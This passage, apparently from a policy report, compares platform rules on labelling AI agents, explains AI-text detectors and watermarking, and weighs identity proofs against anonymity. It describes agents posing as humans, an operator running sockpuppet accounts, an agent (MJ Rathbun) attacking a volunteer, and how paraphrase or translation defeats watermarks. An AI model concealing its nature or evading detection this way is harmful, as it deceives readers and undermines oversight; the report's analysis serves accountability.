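| TikTok | Not for spam or fake engagement | Realistic AI images, audio and video | No | No | Removal |
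| LinkedIn | No, members must be real people | No general duty on members | No | Not applicable | Restriction or ban |
| Bluesky | Yes | The account, through a label the operator sets | Yes, if the account has the label | No | Removal for unwanted replies |
| Mastodon | Each server decides | The account, where the server requires it | Yes, if the account has the label | Each server decides | Each server decides |
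| GitHub | Yes, if a person sets it up and is responsible for it | Nothing | No | No | Suspension |
| Wikipedia | Yes, after approval | The account | Yes | Yes, by username | Blocking |
| Substack | No specific ban known | No general rule known | No | No | None specific to AI |
| Medium (2024) | No specific rule known | Stories written with AI | Yes | No | Less distribution and no paywall income |

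A label on an account covers everything the agent writes there, while the requirement to label a post usually depends on whether it contains realistic footage or sound. Meta requires a label on a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, but not on images. On Threads, Joan Pell's written posts would need no label, and neither would the portrait that makes readers think she is a woman. If Martin Reeve published the same posts as recordings in a realistic AI voice, he would have to label them.

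YouTube (2026) now shows its AI label directly below a long video or on top of a short one. Since May it has also used automatic detection, because creators don't always declare their use of AI.

Medium's rule does cover text, but it gives writers little reason to disclose AI use. Medium bars AI-generated stories from its paid programme whether or not the author discloses the AI, so a writer who discloses it gives up income they would have kept if it had gone undetected.

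GitHub's terms make a person responsible for each automated account but do not require that person to identify themselves to other users. Scott Shambaugh could therefore see MJ Rathbun's account but had no way to find its operator.

### X's rules for bots

Twitter, as X was then called, adopted its disclosure rule in March 2020. According to Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020), developers who used its tools to post automatically had to make clear that an account was a bot and who ran it. The rule survives in X's *Developer Policy*, and X's guidelines for developers explain how to comply. The operator must:

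- switch on the "Automated" label on the bot's profile;
- state in the biography that the account is a bot and who operates it;
- link it to an account that a human manages;
- never let it impersonate a human.

One sample biography reads "Bot by @yourcompany", which suggests that a username is enough. Readers would then have someone to contact but might not learn the operator's legal name.

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, let bots post to inform or entertain. A bot may reply only to people who have shown that they want a reply, only once per interaction, and it must let them opt out. Operators need X's written approval before using AI to write replies. Bots may not like posts, and nobody may automate several accounts for substantially the same purpose.

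Suppose Joan's social media account is on X. It could keep posting a link to the blog every morning, but Reeve would need X's approval before Joan answered anyone. He would have to write something like "Automated account managed by Martin Reeve" in the biography, and Joan's human name, portrait and life story would probably count as impersonating a human. The 20 agents that praised his flats would break X's rule against automating several accounts for one purpose. Their 380 likes would break its ban on automated likes, though EU law doesn't require anyone to mark them.

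On paper, X requires more of Joan's operator than the EU does. But an operator could easily miss some of X's requirements, because X spreads them over several pages. X's *About automated account labels* attributes the label requirement to the automation rules, yet the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention a label and tells operators only not to "surprise or mislead users". The labels page is undated and still describes labels as a feature for accounts that accept an invitation to a test group.

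X also has a "Made with AI" label for individual posts. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) describes it as basically optional for authors, though X adds it to some images that its software identifies as AI-generated. Since March 2026, X has penalized nondisclosure in one case, AI videos of armed conflict. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) reports that anyone who posts such a video without disclosing that it is AI loses revenue-sharing payments for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. X doesn't stop them from sharing the video.

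### Wikipedia's approval process

On the English-language Wikipedia, an operator may not run a bot until other editors have approved what it will do. The process has five steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, with a page that identifies it as a bot and links to the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request describing the task, the pages it will affect and how often the bot will edit.
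3. Editors discuss the request. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, may then allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits.
4. The operator reports the results, and editors inspect what the bot did.
5. If the group approves the task, the account receives a "bot" flag, which marks its edits in the lists that editors use to follow changes.

Approval covers only the task in the request, so an operator who wants the bot to do something else has to apply again. The operator must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or that nobody approved. ClueBot NG, for example, removes vandalism without waiting for a person, but its page shows who runs it and editors can report its mistakes.

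Wikipedia requires automated accounts to disclose that they are AI and who operates them, but nobody has to publish a legal name. Most operators are known only by a username, but that username has an editing history and a reputation, and other editors can use it to contact the operator.

Wikipedia's model also makes enforcement simpler, because an administrator can block an unapproved bot without proving that it harmed or deceived anyone. But an undeclared bot can still edit from an ordinary account until somebody notices, so approval mostly controls operators who are willing to ask for it.

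A trial would also be less informative for Joan than for most Wikipedia bots. If a bot repairs broken links, editors can check each of 50 edits, and the next thousand will be much the same. Joan chooses a new subject every morning, and Reeve can rewrite the persona file after the trial. A platform could approve Joan to report on council meetings, but it would have to review Joan again if Reeve asked for a harsher tone towards people who object to new housing.

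### What Reddit changed in 2026

Reddit has moved some way towards Wikipedia's model. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Automated accounts that follow Reddit's rules now carry an "App" label. Huffman's aim, quoted by Social Media Today, is that "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not".

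Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label: "Developer Platform App" for bots built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" for other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Reddit used to label the content these tools produced, but since 31 March it has labelled the account's profile. Social Media Today instead describes the label as part of the username, which readers see beside every comment, whereas they may never open a profile. Registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, but the label doesn't identify the developer to readers.

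Reddit may ask an undeclared account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a human is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expects such checks to be rare. The first checks used passkeys and Face ID, which work on the user's own device. Reddit wants to confirm that a person exists without finding out who they are, because anonymity is much of the site's appeal.

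Reddit isn't trying to stop people from posting AI-written text. Huffman calls it annoying but thinks it will be part of how people communicate, and he lets each community set its own standards. Where a community has no rule, a person who pastes in an AI's comments all day doesn't need a label, but an agent that posts the same comments by itself does.

In March, Reddit said it was removing about 100,000 accounts a day, often before users saw them. According to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit's updated systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in July, and users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. These figures cover spam in general, so they don't show how many of the accounts were AI agents or how many agents Reddit missed.

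Reddit is also making registration a condition of access. It announced on 30 September that in March 2027 it would close the public data interface that many bots use to read and post. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that 14,000 apps have registered, and that developers who have neither registered nor responded to Reddit will start to lose access on 12 January. After March, bots will have to run on Reddit's developer platform or under a written agreement with the company.

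This should give Reddit a contact for nearly every bot that uses its official tools. It will do less about agents that control an ordinary web browser, since those don't need the data interface.

### What happens when a platform suspects a bot

X and Reddit mostly depend on operators to declare their bots, and look for suspicious behaviour in accounts whose operators haven't. Unlike Wikipedia, they don't require every bot to pass a public trial.

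X has tried several times this year to remove undeclared bots. In February its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X might suspend accounts if no human was "tapping on the screen", according to PiunikaWeb. This warning is hard to reconcile with X's written rules, which allow automated posting. In July X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts. Bier explained that X's core value is "an authentic pulse on humanity", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

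X now also asks accounts it suspects of being bots to prove that they have a human user. The user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X plans to accept a hand wave in front of the camera as well.

These checks show that a person is available, but not that the person writes the posts. Reeve could film himself for ten seconds and Joan could keep replying to residents, unless X compared his face with Joan's portrait. University of Zurich researchers, who said they had read each AI comment before posting it on Reddit, could have passed a human check just as easily. The checks are a bigger obstacle to someone who runs hundreds of accounts, if the platform notices the same face or phone each time.

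Detection also catches human users. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, point out that people also post repetitively by hand, so repetition doesn't prove that an account is automated. PiunikaWeb describes a wave of complaints about suspensions on X, including one from a user who said an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months. Outsiders can't tell how many of these users had broken the rules.

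Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing automatic labels that would explain how a post used AI and why X's software flagged it. This would make X's decisions easier to challenge, because authors could dispute specific points. X could also use their responses to improve the software. But a human author could still lose readers because of a false label while disputing it, and Hutchinson suggests that users may be less willing to share a flagged post.

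### How many accounts comply?

There appears to be no public audit of what share of AI agents on any large platform carry the required label. An auditor can count the labeled accounts but would also need to count the unlabeled agents, whose operators may be hiding them. The platforms' removal figures don't provide that count, because the 42,000 chatbot accounts X removed could have been most of the undeclared agents on the site or a tiny fraction of them.

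Auditors can avoid this problem for images and video by posting AI content themselves, because they then know how many items should have a label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, did this in 2025 with more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them.

That audit measured how well platforms recognise AI content, not how often ordinary users declare it. It also predates YouTube's automatic detection. AI text would probably be labelled less often, since it can easily lose any metadata before it reaches a platform and most of these platforms don't require a label on it.

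A similar audit of agents would have to run undeclared ones and record how many the platform detected. The auditor would break the platform's rules and, if the agents talked to anyone, deceive users much as the Zurich team did. An audit could avoid both problems by checking whether agents that their operators have declared elsewhere, such as on a research group's website, are also labelled on their social media profiles. But operators who disclose in one place are likely to disclose in others, so the result would overstate compliance.

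X also restricts this research. Its *Developer Policy* requires X's written permission to publish findings from its data that identify rule-breaking behaviour. X has a separate application process for researchers who seek data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Once Reddit closes its public data interface, academics will need Reddit's agreement, or will have to use Reddit's own platform, to continue their work. Both companies have reasons to limit bulk copying of their data, but these restrictions will make it harder for outsiders to check whether the labels work.

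### Why platforms want some bots and not others

Agents post at all hours and reply to everyone. This can make a platform look busier, but it can also drive away the people whose attention the platform sells to advertisers. Engadget notes that bot spam brought down the short-lived relaunch of Digg, a site similar to Reddit.

Reddit has another reason to keep its conversations human. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that OpenAI and Alphabet have deals to use Reddit's content, and that chatbots often cite the site because people see it as a source of honest opinions. Companies therefore plant hidden advertising there, hoping chatbots will repeat it. If enough of them succeed, Reddit's content will be worth less to the AI companies that pay for it. This gives Reddit a strong incentive to remove accounts that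 pose as customers, but a weaker one to tell readers who runs a labelled bot.

X's interests are more divided. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after removing the 42,000 chatbot accounts, X released tools that let brands build automated agents to answer customers. Hutchinson later wrote that X's launch of Grok bot accounts may have made its bot problem worse. X can consistently ban anonymous reply bots while allowing a shop's labelled assistant, but it also decides which AI reply bots to approve and has a commercial interest in those decisions.

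In 2023 Meta went further and created its own personas, AI characters with names, pictures, life stories and profiles on Facebook and Instagram. One of them, Liv, presented herself as a Black queer mother of two. Meta deleted the remaining profiles in January 2025 after users rediscovered them and objected. The profiles had carried the label "AI managed by Meta", which disclosed both that the characters were AI and who ran them. Many users were still angry that a company had invented a Black mother and her children, a complaint the label didn't address.

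## Can an AI author that does not disclose be found out?

Platforms learn about most declared bots from their operators. If an operator doesn't disclose, someone else has to work out whether the author is an AI from the writing, the account's behaviour or non-public records. They may miss an AI author or wrongly accuse a human one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

### Can readers tell?

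Most people do little better than chance at telling whether an AI wrote a text. Dibia summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or an AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging poems were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

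*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that readers also struggle to recognise AI-written news. When they judged who had written news fragments, they gave human and AI-written ones almost the same ratings. Text from small models that anyone can download was as hard to recognise as text from GPT-4o. Readers improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements, but after about 30 they became less accurate and more likely to call any fragment fake.

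Professional experience helps a little. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. If they had acted on those judgements, they would have wrongly suspected more than a third of the human authors.

Experience with AI seems to help more. Dibia cites a study in which people who used language models daily for their own writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. A popular blog probably has a few such readers, and one of them could alert the rest. But other readers can't easily tell a skilled judge from a confident bad one, such as the Amazon reviewer who thought a book published before ChatGPT read like ChatGPT.

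Conversation doesn't reliably expose an AI either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then choose the human. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected an AI to struggle with Finnish language and culture, but judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

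Joan Pell's readers have more evidence than these participants had, because they have months of posts and live in the town that Joan writes about. Somebody may notice that nobody has ever met her at a council meeting. That would be a good reason to doubt the biography, but readers could notice the same thing about a human blogger with a pen name and a false portrait.

### Software that judges the writing

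AI-text detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI writing. Most commercial detectors are AI models trained on examples of both. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions that overusing the word "quietly" or sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" can give an AI away.

Early detectors wrongly flagged many people's writing as AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18. The detectors were less likely to flag the essays after an AI had revised them.

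The best current detectors make far fewer false accusations. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven and ranked Pangram, a commercial product, first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample that included news articles and Reddit posts, along with every text that the researchers had generated with recent models. (With no errors in 200 texts, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 1.5%.)

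A larger test shows how much these results depend on which AI wrote the text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts from papers published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly flagged one (0.02%) as AI-written. They also gave it 400 rewrites of such abstracts by each of 23 AI models. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

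Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to find out why. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, a detector typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by the model it was trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of rewrites by each of 18 of 20 newer models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. These two models' vocabularies differed most from those of their predecessors, which suggests that detectors partly learn which words particular models tend to use.

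Running many detectors together doesn't solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each model, and caught nearly every rewrite. But the combination also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with 1% for each detector alone. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The task may also explain the difference between Pangram's perfect score in *Synthetic Sources?* and its misses here. Nakajima and Mizuno's models reduced a human abstract to its key points and wrote it out again, so the new version kept the content and probably some of the technical vocabulary. Joan's summaries of council minutes fall between a rewrite and an original text, so neither result gives a reliable miss rate for *The Public Gallery*. The false-flag rate may not apply either, since residents'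 comments are much less polished than published abstracts.

Even a small rate of false flags matters when few of the authors are AIs. Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 blogs, 200 of which secretly belong to AI agents, with a detector that catches 70% of the AI blogs. It will correctly flag 140 blogs. If it also flags 0.02% of the human blogs, it will add about two false accusations. If it flags 1% of them, it will add 98, and about 40% of the accused will be innocent.

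The wording of a detector's verdict can add to the errors. "98% AI-generated" might mean a 98% probability that an AI wrote the text, or that 98% of the text looks AI-written, and Schnell warns that people may accuse a writer merely because the text resembles AI writing. Some detectors also have a "mixed" category. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but that false flags increased about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and accepted less confident ones.

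### How a watermark works

A watermark makes detection easier because the AI company puts a signal in the text as the model writes. The green-list method, which researchers published in 2023, is the simplest version to explain:

1. The model gives every possible next token a score. A token is a word or part of a word, and a higher score makes it more likely to come next.
2. The program combines a secret key with the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random and changes as the text changes.
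3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of each green token.
4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again.
5. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

A reader can't see the watermark's pattern, because every word is one the model might have chosen anyway. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) uses the example of a paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the ordinary version.

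Four out of eight is what chance predicts, and seven could still be luck. The detector therefore needs to know how surprising its count is, which it measures with a z-score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance.

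Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, so g = 0.5, and the watermark raises the green share to 70%. A reply of 60 tokens, or about 45 words, then has 42 green tokens where chance predicts 30. The standard deviation is about 3.9, so z is about 3.1. If a detector flags everything with at least that score, it will wrongly flag about 970 of every million human posts of the same length. (This figure uses the normal distribution, and an exact calculation gives about 1,300.)

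A 200-token post with 140 green tokens, where chance predicts 100, has a z of about 5.7. Fewer than one human post in 100 million would score that high. The share of green tokens is the same as before, but a longer text is much less likely to reach that share by chance.

The detector also misses fewer AI posts when they are longer. The 70% is an average, so about half of the AI's 60-token replies would fall below the threshold of 3.1. At 200 tokens, the detector would miss about three posts in a thousand with the same threshold.

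### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of green and red lists. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that the model draws several candidates for the next token, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The program gives each candidate scores that depend on the secret key and the preceding tokens, usually the last four. The candidates then compete in rounds, where the higher score wins, and the final winner is added to the text.

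*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes a version in which each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a single round between two different words, such as "grey" and "overcast", the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so it has a 75% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% for a word in unmarked text. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high.

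If the model can produce only one next word, both candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. A watermark is therefore weak in computer code, where many words have to be exact. Joan's posts are full of names, dates and vote counts, so they may carry a weaker signal than an opinion post of the same length.

With suitable settings, the tournament doesn't favour any word overall, because a different key or context could have made "grey" win instead of "overcast". Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that an evaluation of SynthID-Text on about 20 million live responses found no statistically significant decline in users' feedback. Nemecek and colleagues also found no measurable loss of quality in prose from two smaller models. An operator who wants well-written posts therefore has little reason to avoid the watermark.

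Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models in August 2026 and later extended it to older ones. The watermark is applied worldwide, including to text requested through the API, which programs such as OpenClaw use. If Joan runs on a supported Claude model, its posts probably carry the watermark even if Martin Reeve did nothing to add it.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October and planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. But developers who build on OpenAI's models have to switch the watermark on themselves, so if Joan runs on one of those models, its posts may carry no watermark.

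A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts would catch the watermark in the 70% example more than 99.9% of the time at 200 tokens. Real watermarks are much fainter than that one. The table shows detection rates from two sets of tests with the same 1% false positive rate.

| Watermark | Tester | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on two small open models | Nemecek and colleagues | 39% | 56–59% |
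| textGrain on psychology text | OpenAI | About 80% | About 95% |

The table doesn't prove that textGrain is better, because the models and texts differed. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest detector, which averages the scores. Google's release includes a detector that learns from examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) found that this detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the test on Claude itself, because the company hasn't published its settings.

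### What a watermark can't settle

Short replies contain little evidence of AI authorship, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require text under 200 tokens to be marked. Rewriting part of a text weakens its watermark, and translating the text or rewriting it completely usually destroys the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

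Some models don't watermark their text. Companies can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private computer and choose whether to watermark its text. A law can require the company to offer a watermark but can't make a distant hobbyist leave it on.

Each company's detector also finds only that company's mark, and running a text through several detectors makes it more likely that human writing is wrongly flagged. If ten detectors each flagged 1% of human texts and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of human texts would be flagged at least once. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies working with Google on shared watermarking tools that use SynthID. But OpenAI chose its own method for text, so the two companies still need separate text detectors.

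Most residents couldn't run these tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their detectors, as the Code allows. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no way to test for Claude's mark, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as in private preview.

A detector that finds Claude's mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. A Spanish-speaking resident could write a column herself and ask Claude to translate it, and Claude would choose every word of the English version. She would have used AI, but for someone asking whether Joan exists, she would still be the author. The absence of a mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, either.

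Anthropic says Claude's watermark doesn't identify the user, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could design one that does, by giving each customer a different key or encoding an account number in the text. Such a watermark would help someone trace an agent's operator, but it would also let the company trace everyone who used the model to write anonymously. Outsiders can't check which design a company uses, so they have to trust its description or wait for an independent audit.

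### Evidence from the account

An account's habits can show that an agent runs it, even when its text doesn't. A resident who notices that Joan replies promptly at three in the morning, week after week, can reasonably suspect a machine. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of continual activity on GitHub were similar evidence of one.

These patterns show that software runs the account, but a person may still write the text. Someone who works nights and schedules her posts for six each morning might look much like Joan. The error rate of such evidence is also hard to estimate. A watermark detector can calculate how often chance would produce a given score, but no comparable formula exists for how often a human keeps odd hours.

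Platforms have better evidence than readers. They can see whether posts arrive through their developer tools, and whether several accounts share a device or an internet connection. These records can reveal that one operator runs 20 accounts, although people in the same office or household may also share a connection. If Reeve blogs on his own website, his web host has the records instead, and it has less reason to check them.

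The company that provides the model may have the most direct evidence, if it keeps copies of the model's output. It could search them for one of Joan's posts, and an exact match of 600 words would almost never be a coincidence. It would still have to check the request, because a model asked only to correct the spelling in a resident's post would also output a near copy of it. The company's account records could then identify Reeve, or at least whoever pays for the model.

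The EU's Code of Practice (Bontcheva et al.) makes it optional for companies to keep logs for identifying AI-written text. A company that keeps them has to log only the model's output, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The Code doesn't call for companies to keep users' prompts, which would often be the best evidence of whether a human or the AI wrote a text.

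These limits protect the many people who use AI for private letters or confidential work, but they also mean that an investigator may find nothing. Logs are even less useful when an operator spreads the work among several companies, as MJ Rathbun's did. A model run on a private computer leaves no record with any company.

### Proving who is behind an account

Platforms could avoid some of these problems by asking accounts for proof instead of trying to detect AI. An honest agent could prove which operator it belongs to, and a human could prove that a real person holds the account. Readers could then be more cautious about accounts that offer no proof, and nobody would have to accuse those accounts of being bots.

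To get a signed agent identifier, an operator registers an agent and receives a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The agent signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from the registered agent and that nobody has altered it since. GovAI's proposal for labelling agents' actions relies on such signatures. They would stop an impostor from posting as Joan, but an operator who wants Joan to pass as a person wouldn't register the agent.

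An identity wallet is an app that stores verified facts about a person. She can use it to prove her name, or to prove only that she is over 18. EU law gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens one. A platform could ask whoever opens an account to prove their identity this way, and keep the record private unless a court asked for it. A councillor whom Joan had defamed could then find Reeve. Like X's selfie checks, this check wouldn't show who writes the posts.

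A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing her name. An issuer checks once that she exists and hasn't already received a credential. When she joins a website, her device sends a cryptographic proof that she holds a valid credential. It also sends a code that stays the same on that site but is different on every other site. The site can use the code to limit her to one account, but two sites can't compare their codes to tell that they share a user.

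This would be most useful against large numbers of fake residents. To run 20 accounts in support of his flats, Reeve would need 20 people willing to lend or sell him their credentials. It would do little about Joan alone, because Reeve could use his own credential.

| Proof | What it establishes | Who could issue it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identifier | A message came from a particular registered agent | An AI company, a platform or an independent registry | The registry may know the operator, and others can follow the agent from site to site |
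| Identity wallet | A person's legal identity, or one fact about her | A government or a body it approves | A platform that records names can leak them or have to hand them over |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a real person with only one credential from that issuer | A government, a company or another trusted body | The issuer has to check documents or a body scan, even if websites never see them |

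How much privacy people give up to get a personhood credential depends heavily on how the issuer first checks them. World, which offers such a credential, scans people's irises. A government could use existing identity documents instead, but people without documents would then be unable to prove that they are human. If there were several issuers, one person could collect several credentials unless the issuers compared their records, which would require sharing more information about everyone.

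### Which breaches could an authority catch?

The easiest violation for an authority to catch would be an AI company's failure to add a watermark it has promised. The authority can generate as much text as it needs with the company's system and check it with the company's detector, which the Code requires signatories to provide to regulators free of charge. It knows that an AI wrote the text, so it doesn't risk accusing a human author, and it can use samples long enough that chance couldn't plausibly explain the detector's failure to find a watermark. It can also start a conversation with an agent to see whether the agent discloses that it is AI.

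Operators are harder to catch. The table assumes that somebody has a reason to investigate the account.

| Breach | Best evidence | How often it would work | Risk of a wrong accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unlabelled post of about 300 words from a model with a watermark | The company's detector | 56–95% in the tests above, before any editing | About 1% for human text |
| One short unlabelled reply | Usually none in the text itself | Seldom | High if someone relies on style alone |
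| Unlabelled posts from a model with no watermark | A style detector such as Pangram | 20–94% for AI rewrites of scientific abstracts | 0.02% for old scientific abstracts, unknown for blogs |
| One operator posing as many people | Platform records or personhood credentials | Unknown | Unknown, with shared connections the main danger |
| An agent that falsely says it is human | The reply, plus proof that an AI wrote it | As often as the proof can be found | The same as for that proof |
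| No operator named | The page itself, once an AI is known to run it | Nearly always, but finding the operator needs account records | Low for the missing name, higher for guesses about who it is |

An investigator can do much better by testing many posts from the same account. Suppose Joan's posts carry a SynthID-Text mark and the detector catches 57% of them. It should flag about 17 of 30 posts. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written posts, a human blogger would have an average of 0.3 posts flagged out of 30, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 87,000. Five flagged posts would therefore be strong evidence that a marked AI model had produced much of the blog's text.

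This calculation assumes that false flags are independent of each other. That is roughly true for a watermark, because the key has nothing to do with the writer's style, but it isn't true for a style detector. If a resident's plain, formal English resembles an AI's, the detector may flag her every morning, and 30 flags will be little better evidence of AI authorship than one.

Investigators also can't determine from repeated tests whether the EU's exemption for human-reviewed text applies, because a reviewed post and an unreviewed one can have the same words and watermark. To prove that Reeve stopped reading the blog after its first month, an authority would need his records, his admission or a mistake that no careful editor could have missed.

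## What could a duty to disclose damage, and would a narrower duty avoid it?

If an authority can't tell from a blog's text whether an AI wrote it, the authority has to question the people behind the blog. Some of them will have good reasons to stay anonymous, and others will have written every word themselves.

### Anonymity

Suppose a council clerk discovers that a contract went to a councillor's brother. Her colleagues would recognise her writing even under a pen name, so she gives the documents to an AI agent, which writes the story and publishes it under an invented name. If a rule put her name on the story, she could lose her job, and other clerks who found similar evidence would probably keep quiet.

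An AI label wouldn't identify her, but enforcing it might expose other people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued this in 2018 against the first version of SB 1001, California's bot law. That version covered every bot that talked to people online, whatever its purpose. It also let users report suspected bots and gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove them. In a letter to the state senate, EFF (2018) warned that the state might be unable to enforce the bill without unmasking anonymous speakers. EFF expected events to go roughly like this:

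1. Someone who dislikes an account reports it as a bot.
2. The platform labels or removes it, because that is quicker and safer than investigating.
3. The account's human owner objects.
4. The platform asks her to prove who she is.

*Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that sets out EFF's case most fully, lists journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence among those the fourth step could endanger. The first step is also realistic. EFF said people had learned to abuse platforms' existing rules to target pro-democracy activists in Vietnam and Muslim civil rights leaders in the United States.

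California removed the reporting procedure and narrowed the law to sales and elections. EFF called this a victory, and conceded that "merely labeling an account as a bot does not pierce anonymity". So EFF mainly objected to a broad duty with hasty enforcement. A better procedure would answer part of that objection. Lamo and Calo would combine anonymous proof that an account is human with penalties for falsely reporting someone as a bot to silence them. Penalties might deter a councillor who reports a critic out of spite, but not one who sincerely believes that the critic is a bot.

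Having to name the operator is more dangerous for the clerk, because no procedure can protect her once her name is published. The argument for naming her is that she may be wrong about the contract, and the councillor's brother would then need a correction. He could get one through an anonymous contact address, and would need her name only to sue.

### Judging the text by its content

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, argued on its own behalf that work should be judged on its merits. In *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) wrote, "Open source is supposed to be about code quality, not contributor identity." On this view, who or what wrote a report doesn't affect whether it is true, but an AI label gives people an excuse to ignore it. If Joan Pell correctly reported that the council had broken its own spending rules, a councillor could dismiss the report by saying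 that Joan doesn't exist.

Human critics of disclosure rules make a similar case. In another letter about the Californian bill, EFF (2018) argued that a label that stops people listening can harm a speaker as much as a ban would. In *Between hype and fear*, the US judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains why she hasn't ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI. She doubts that such orders necessarily make court filings more reliable. The experiments partly support this objection, since an AI label can make the same article seem less accurate.

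Judging a text by its content works best when readers can check the content. A programmer can run a piece of code and time it, but people who read Joan's account of a meeting usually take the author's word for what happened. They therefore need some idea of how far to trust the author.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) suggests that AI authorship is relevant to accuracy. The researchers ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025, and it flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims. AI may not account for all of this difference, because smaller local papers used AI more and may also have fewer people checking facts. The AI models used for these articles are also more than a year old.

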